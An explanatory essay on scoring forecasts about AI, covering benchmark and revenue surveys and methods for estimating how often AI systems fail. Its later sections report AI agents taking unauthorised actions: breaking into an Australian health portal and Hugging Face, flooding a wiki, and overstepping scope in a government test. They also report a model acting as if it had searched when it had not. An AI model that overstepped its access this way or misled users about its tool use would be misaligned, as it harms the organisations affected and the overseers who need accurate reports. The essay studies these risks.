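A baseline is a forecast that anyone could make without special insight. "No change" repeats the latest value, and "trend continued" extends recent growth. If S is the forecaster's score and B the baseline's, and lower scores are better, then skill is

1 − S / B.

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill.

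Simple baselines can be hard to beat. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individuals failed to beat either of two baselines on the 38 questions that had settled. One baseline assumed no change and the other extended the past trend. The forecasters' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline and none that it beat the trend.

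The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks change fast, so a forecast of "no change" is usually easy to beat, and a forecast that extends the trend is a harder test. But a new benchmark may not have a trend yet. For example, FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3.

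A baseline also has to start from the right value. AI Digest told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The Brier score handles yes/no questions. For a numerical question, such as what the best score will be on 31 December, a forecaster can spread probability over many values, and the usual rule is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It converts the question into a yes/no question at every threshold x ("will the result be x or lower?"), computes a Brier score for each, and adds them up across the range:

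CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a result at or below x, y is the actual result, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. If a forecaster puts all her probability on one number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result. A median on its own can therefore be judged by its distance from the result, although it doesn't show how sure the forecaster was.

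Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7 RE-Bench tasks*, a thinly traded market from January 2025, is a small example. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Traders spread probability across six score bands. The table scales the prices to add up to 100%, then turns the bands into yes/no questions. The actual result was 1.13.

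| Claim about the best score | Market's probability | Truth | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 6% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Below 1.0 | 19% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Below 1.2 | 38% | 1 | 0.38 |
| Below 1.4 | 67% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Below 1.6 | 86% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Average | | | 0.11 |

A forecast of no change would have put all its probability in the lowest band, since the best AI score at the time was about 0.6, and would have received a forecast score of 0.40, where lower is better. Giving each band an equal chance would have scored 0.106, slightly better than the market's 0.110. The market did worse because traders put 62% on an AI score of 1.2 or more.

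An early analysis by Metaculus applied both rules to its own AI questions. On 64 yes/no questions, its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%, a skill of 0.17. On 88 numerical questions, its average CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly, a skill of 0.44. Critics who looked at a subset of the yes/no questions had called the performance close to chance. Metaculus staff replied that in a simulation where the community's average probabilities were exactly right, its score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

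These scores are averages over each question's life. If a forecast was 60% for the first third of the period and 90% for the rest, and the event happened, the score is 0.16 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 2/3 = 0.06. The average therefore mixes early forecasts with later, easier ones. The record is also old and covers funding and legislation as well as capabilities, so it is weak evidence about how well people forecast AI now. Metaculus's more recent analyses do not update it. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, they compare AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters, and the professionals were still ahead.

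### Results of the 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all those surveyed expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, respondents probably expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the change forecast |
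|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B | 44% |

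The last column divides the median forecaster's expected change by the actual change, so a figure below 100% means the forecast was too low. The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all six questions. It was much less accurate than "no change" on a seventh, about the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. That share rose from about 0.45% to 0.625%, while the median forecast was 2%.

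The Cybench forecast was the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents left and found two likely causes. Some people called the tasks hard without extrapolating from past scores, and many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to their models' hacking abilities. The wrong starting value probably contributed too. If respondents had expected the same 27-point gain from 45%, they would have forecast 72% and been off by 10 points instead of 20.

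SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median was too high. Forecasters expected companies to compete hard on it and scores to climb quickly to the benchmark's ceiling. The AI 2027 scenario's forecast was also too high. It was 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Epoch AI's writer was puzzled by the shortfall and doubted that faulty problems explained it, because earlier estimates were that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors.

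OpenAI's later audit makes faulty problems a more plausible explanation than they seemed at the time. It found bad tests in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and a model that failed all of those could score at most 84%. But 84% can't be a hard ceiling, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

The other results are less exact than they look. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. OSWorld's maintainers had changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result came from a Gemini 3 Pro run on only five of the seven tasks, and untested newer models might have scored higher.

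Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70.0% on Cybench to 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, 57.7% did. All 111 revenue ranges were for the same outcome, so together they amount to one test of calibration.

### Revenue

The organisers asked for annualised revenue, meaning revenue at the current rate multiplied up to a full year. Someone who read this as total revenue for 2025 would have answered too low. Of the 33 explanations that Epoch AI read, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to the full-year total, and the rest were vague. Misreading also matters less because the survey listed an annualised figure as the starting value, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have reached the same answer either way.

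The starting value was a bigger problem. It was $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. From the correct start, that gives $21.8 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. Many respondents were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, but revenue actually grew 4.8 times. Continuing the trend from the correct start would therefore also have given too low a forecast, at most $19.2 billion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

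### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities. When the survey opened, its framework had four categories, each rated low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave a probability that each rating would rise past a stated level by the end of 2025.

| Category | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
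| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | |
| Brier score | | | | 0.2575 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the median's skill relative to that baseline is −0.03. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, which voided the fourth question.

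Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters were bad at this. Even if their probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, all three would have come out Yes about 12% of the time. "No change" would have been a poor baseline here, since someone certain that no rating would rise would have scored 1, the worst possible score.

The result depends heavily on the question about chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void that question too, because OpenAI's new framework tracked the risk differently. Epoch AI later reported it as Yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original standard. Without this question, the Brier score is 0.141, much better than guessing 50% on every question.

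Forecasters who gave this event a low probability often argued that a model would struggle to help experts invent a new kind of threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon models would do so. An event that can happen in either of two ways is at least as likely as each way alone, so a forecaster who thinks mainly about one of them will tend to give too low a probability.

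### Whether the errors share a direction

In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was too low on five of the six questions about benchmarks and revenue. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would share a direction about 22% of the time. The evidence of a bias toward low forecasts is weaker still because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and two of the five errors were tiny. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasts on some of the same questions were all below the outcomes too, at 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 52.3% for OSWorld, 62.3% for Cybench and $19.7 billion for revenue, but only three or four people had answered each question.

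The pattern is clearer in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
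| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters especially. The same people were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the benchmark part of this finding in September 2025. Later that year it asked its standing panel of AI experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December.

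If forecasters repeat an error after it has been published, that suggests inefficiency, because they could have corrected for it. LiveCodeBench Pro is a weak example, though, because the relevant set had only 15 problems, according to a note beneath the institute's post. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more about 16% of the time. When many models attempt small sets and only the best score counts, a lucky run is likely to determine how the forecast question resolves.

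Accuracy on benchmark questions is also weak evidence of who is right on larger questions. In the tournament, accuracy on settled questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophic risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. No one can yet score forecasts of arrival dates, such as Metaculus's for the first general AI system, though their movement over time can be tested.

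### Forecasts for 2026

The next AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026 and covers the state of AI at the end of that year, so its forecasts cannot receive final scores until then. One of its questions concerns the time horizons of AI models, as estimated by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes at a given success rate. Play-money traders are betting on this question in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, where they gave a probability of just over 50% to a doubling time of less than four months.

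*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked a panel to estimate the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The panel responded between 20 April and 11 May, and the median estimates were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

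Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, has publicly scored her own predictions. She came third in the 2025 survey, even though she forecast about $17 billion of revenue and was too high on almost every benchmark. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave medians and 20th to 80th percentile ranges for the end of the year. Her median for combined annualised revenue was $110 billion ($60 billion to $300 billion), and her median for METR's horizon at a 50% success rate was 24 hours (15 to about 40). The best model then had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, so her median was already above the trend.

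A month later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The measurement alone only weakly supports that revision. Its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. At two doublings a year, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours in the two and a half months between the models, which is inside the interval. Cotra also relied on other evidence, such as agents building a web browser or a compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months.

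Her January post also listed ten tasks. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20%. Her 13 August scorecard on Planned Obsolescence (2026) used judgments from two AI models, Fable and Sol, which sometimes disagreed.

| Area | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
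| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

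Her Brier score in August was 0.16, counting only "done" and "probably done" as successes. If AI systems manage the party and the video by December and nothing else changes, it will fall to 0.04, or to 0.10 if the paper also counts as a success. Scoring capability forecasts early is misleading because a task can go from not done to done before the deadline but hardly ever the other way, so a forecaster who was far too cautious can look well calibrated in August.

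Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of December. By 13 August, about 60% of the forecast period had passed, so at a steady pace she should have seen three. She had seen three, or four with the paper. The counts therefore support her conclusion only if the paper is included. By then, AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told her that the systems could not explain such work well enough to write it up on their own.

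She does not think these results should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the 10% she gave in January to near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She chose the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI systems.

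## Forecasting failures of AI systems

Companies advertise their benchmark scores, so a forecasting question about a score usually resolves on time. They have less reason to publicise a failure. A failure may also be too rare to appear in any test, people can disagree about whether it was serious, and outsiders seldom know how many times a system has run.

### What counts as one failure

In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions across 10 of the test's 122 runs and treats them all as one incident. A contract on the number of AI incidents that month could settle at 1, 10 or 19, depending on its rules.

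Severity is just as hard to define. In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, rated the incident's impact "low", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A contract on a "serious" failure has to specify whose rating applies or use a number instead, such as how many people's records leaked. OpenAI's term "misalignment" is too broad to help. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, it means any behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, so it covers both misleading summaries and break-ins.

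A forecaster also needs the number of uses. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a system fails once per million uses on average, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 10,000 uses and 63% over a million. An outsider who doesn't know the number of uses to within a factor of 100 can't tell which of these forecasts is right, however good her estimate of the failure rate.

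### The Medicare breach by date

Information Age reconstructed the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates below are in Australian time; the breach happened on 18 June US time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieves non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
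| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

A contract on whether an AI agent would gain unauthorised access to a government website by the end of July would have settled No, even though such a breach had happened six weeks earlier. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government it had spotted the activity in August, so even an OpenAI employee trading on inside knowledge would have had no reason to buy Yes. The error might never have come to light. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. A contract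 with the same deadline on a breach of any organisation would have settled Yes, because OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The lag between a failure and its disclosure can greatly change a contract's correct price. Suppose failures of some kind arrive at a steady rate and always become public 97 days later. A contract that requires both the failure and its disclosure within the same 92-day quarter can never settle Yes. A one-year contract with the same rule counts only failures in the first 268 days. If the chance of at least one failure during the year is 50%, the chance that this contract settles Yes is 40%, so a forecaster who answers 50% is 10 points too high.

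Long lags between discovery and disclosure are common. On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six other incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates including 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so the company had known about those incidents for 114, 69 and 38 days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the six to October 2025 and reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late. Outside the AI industry, Services Australia reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The average lag in known cases probably underestimates the true average, since the slowest disclosures have yet to happen.

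OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases of unexpected AI behavior within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it has set no timetable for complex cases. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the incidents that traders would most want to bet on still have no publication deadline. The policy also makes incident counts from before and after September 2026 hard to compare, because a rise could come from better reporting alone. OpenAI warned that its reports are not evidence of how often such failures occur.

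Outsiders sometimes report an AI system's failures before its developer does. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

A contract writer can set separate deadlines for when a failure occurs and when it becomes public, for example by paying on a failure that occurs by 31 July and becomes public by 31 January. Traders then have their money tied up for another six months, which widens the range of prices at which nobody trades.

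### From a test rate to a forecast

AISI's 10 affected runs out of 122 give a rate of 8.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval that works well for small counts. With p the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval here is 4.5% to 14.4%. The table shows the chance of at least one affected run, calculated by putting those rates into the earlier formula.

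| Further runs | If the rate is 4.5% | If it is 8.2% | If it is 14.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 8.2% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 37% | 57% | 79% |
| 30 | 75% | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The pooled rate combines models that overstepped at very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Five other models did not overstep in their combined 44 runs. The chance of at least one overstep in ten runs is about 90% for Mythos 5 and 25% for Sol, so the pooled estimate of 57% is a poor forecast for either.

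The interval is also too narrow because the runs were not independent. Some later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would be 3.6% to 17.8%.

A forecaster can't simply apply these rates to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood their actions were real. It has since begun tightening its network controls, so the rates may not hold even in its next test.

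These conditions probably raised the rate, but ordinary use involves many more runs. If the rate were a thousand times lower, 100,000 comparable runs would still produce about eight failures on average.

Judging by OpenAI's own numbers, the gap could be much wider than that. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If 100 organisations were each affected by one run out of a billion in total, the rate would be one in ten million, about 800,000 times lower than AISI's. This comparison is very rough because one organisation may account for many affected runs, the review was still going on, and few of the reviewed runs resembled a hard hacking task.

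### When tests find no failures

The five models with no failures in AISI's test may still have a failure rate above zero. The highest plausible rate is the p at which n clean runs would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n, when p is small. For the 44 clean runs, this upper bound is 6.8%, more than twice the rate observed for Sol.

If a system completes a thousand test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the chance of even one failure in N uses is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 × N runs without a failure. That is 300 tests for every real use, which no company can run for a popular product.

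Testers therefore look for ways to learn more from each run. *PosteriorBench* (2026) poses the problem of efficiently finding likely transcripts that contain a chosen rare behaviour. These transcripts would show what the failure looks like, but a forecaster would still need to know how often it happens.

### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 would look safe in a single test, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%.

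1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b) / a, and convert that score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

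A straight line is expected because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions become nearly straight on this scale.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. A straight-line extrapolation assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability for the worst query is then 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. A tester who saw one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure.

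Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes and models, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

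The method's largest weakness is its assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Jones and colleagues trace errors in their forecasts to chance, a tail that is curved instead of straight, and rare kinds of input missing from the test set. The last always lowers the forecast. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. Jones and colleagues generated their misuse queries with an AI model using set prompts, so their test sets were probably more uniform than real traffic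 and less prone to this error.

Even where the assumption holds, Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test set. Forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million, a thousand times further than they checked.

### Checking a forecast after release

A developer can use conversations with its last model to forecast failures in the next one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted failures in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The forecast was the failure rate in these replies, rather than the model's own estimate of how likely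 it was to fail, and the outcome was the rate in real traffic after release.

For failures whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times between models, the forecast correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. The average forecast was off by a factor of 1.75. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

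Predicting no change was again a hard baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than repeating the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat this baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The simulation is most useful when rates have changed substantially, but forecasters can't know that for certain in advance.

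The method is also unlikely to detect very rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of producing one.

### Public forecasts and insurance premiums

Public forecasts of safety pauses provide very little data for scoring. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus members whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. The question drew 52 forecasters and resolved No for all three companies. The results don't include a final probability, so they can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

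Two other Metaculus questions had end-of-2025 deadlines. In early November 2025, members gave a 0.1% chance that one of the same three companies would announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size. They gave a 0.5% chance that three or more leading labs would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities, according to Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), which had 59 forecasters.

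If both questions resolved No, the Brier scores would be 0.000001 and 0.000025. These near-perfect scores would be weak evidence that the forecasts were good, because No is only 1.11 times as likely under a 0.1% forecast of a pause as under a 10% one. To favour a 1% forecast over a 5% one by ten to one, a tester needs about 56 similar questions that all resolve No.

Deadlines also matter. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. If the question about a joint commitment had had a deadline one year later, it would have been a much closer call.

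The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, could settle questions about how many incidents occur. But its count depends on what people report, a weakness it shares with companies' own disclosures.

An insurance premium for AI failures would also imply a probability. If a policy pays $1 million for a failure within the year and costs $15,000, and the insurer charges 50% more than its expected losses to cover costs and profit, the implied probability is 1%. If the insurer charges three times its expected losses, the implied probability is 0.5%. Outsiders rarely know the markup. Most policies pay according to the size of the loss, so the same premium can reflect either frequent small failures or rare large ones.

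### Scoring a 1% forecast that comes true

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second forecaster considered it ten times less likely. The log score separates them. It is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest forecasts.

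Under the log score, a 1% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if the failure doesn't happen and 4.61 if it does, so one failure that happens adds as much to the total penalty as about 458 that don't. The table shows the total log scores of three forecasters, each of whom gives the same probability to every one of 100 possible failures.

| Forecast for each failure | None happens | One happens | Two happen |
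|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 7.01 | 13.91 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 5.60 | 10.20 |
| 5% | 5.13 | 8.07 | 11.02 |

If one of 100 possible failures happens, it accounts for 82% of the total logarithmic penalty for a forecaster who gave each failure a 1% chance, and almost 99% for one who gave each a 0.1% chance. A forecaster who gave that failure a 0% chance would have an infinitely bad score, however well she did on the other 99 questions.

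The ranking therefore depends on a handful of events and can easily put the wrong forecaster first. If each failure has a true chance of 1% and the failures are independent, all 100 questions resolve No about 37% of the time. The forecaster who said 0.1% then has the best score of the three, although her probabilities were ten times too low.

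## Asking an AI system how likely it is to fail

Replaying old conversations gives a developer one failure rate for a whole category of replies, but someone about to give an AI agent a single job needs the probability that the agent will fail at that job. The model behind the agent can output this probability, or a researcher can estimate it from the model's internal computations.

### The probability to ask for

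Let Y be 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 if it does not. Let h_t be the history up to step t, meaning the instructions, the agent's actions so far and their results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, sets the target for the agent's confidence c_t as

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t).

Earlier training methods mostly scored confidence against the correctness of the current answer or step, which can be very different from the chance of completing the task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. A confidence of 97% is then correct for every step, but the chance of completing the task is only 54% at the start. On other tasks, the chance of completing the task can be higher than the chance of getting a step right, because the agent can recover from a wrong move. When several routes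 lead to a solution, a step may have no single right answer to score against.

There are three ways to estimate this probability:

- **Before the task.** The user gives the model a description of the task and asks for a number.
- **At each step.** The user asks again after every action, when the model has more history to go on.
- **From activations.** A researcher records the numbers that the model's layers compute as it works, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict success from them. The model states no forecast at all.

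### Calibration and discrimination

Besides being calibrated, a model's forecasts of success can discriminate, meaning that tasks it fails get lower forecasts than tasks it completes. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

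Suppose two models attempt the same ten invented tasks and succeed on the same six.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each of the six successes | 60% | 99% |
| Forecast for each of the four failures | 60% | 90% |
| Average forecast minus success rate | 0 points | 35 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a user choose which tasks to check. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who notices that it fails on the tasks where it forecasts 90% can separate its successes from its failures perfectly. The Brier score penalises both faults in one number, and here Model A gets the better score even though it is less useful.

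A formula fitted on past tasks could correct Model B's forecasts by turning 99% into nearly 100% and 90% into nearly 0%, but no formula can separate Model A's ten identical forecasts. In the notation used earlier for efficiency, calibration requires only E[o − f | f] = 0, which means that the forecast does not predict its own error. Someone who knew which four tasks were hard could therefore still forecast more accurately than Model A.

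### Forecasts before the task

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the probability "that I know" in 2022 and found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from recalling facts to completing multi-step tasks.

Models predict their own success less accurately than the early result might suggest. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of success before each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except within the Claude family.

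Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder programming tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. Before a model began each task, a copy of it that could read the code but not run it estimated the chance that the model would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, and it solved 22% of the tasks. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini. Pooling the three models' forecasts would not have made them accurate, because all three fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

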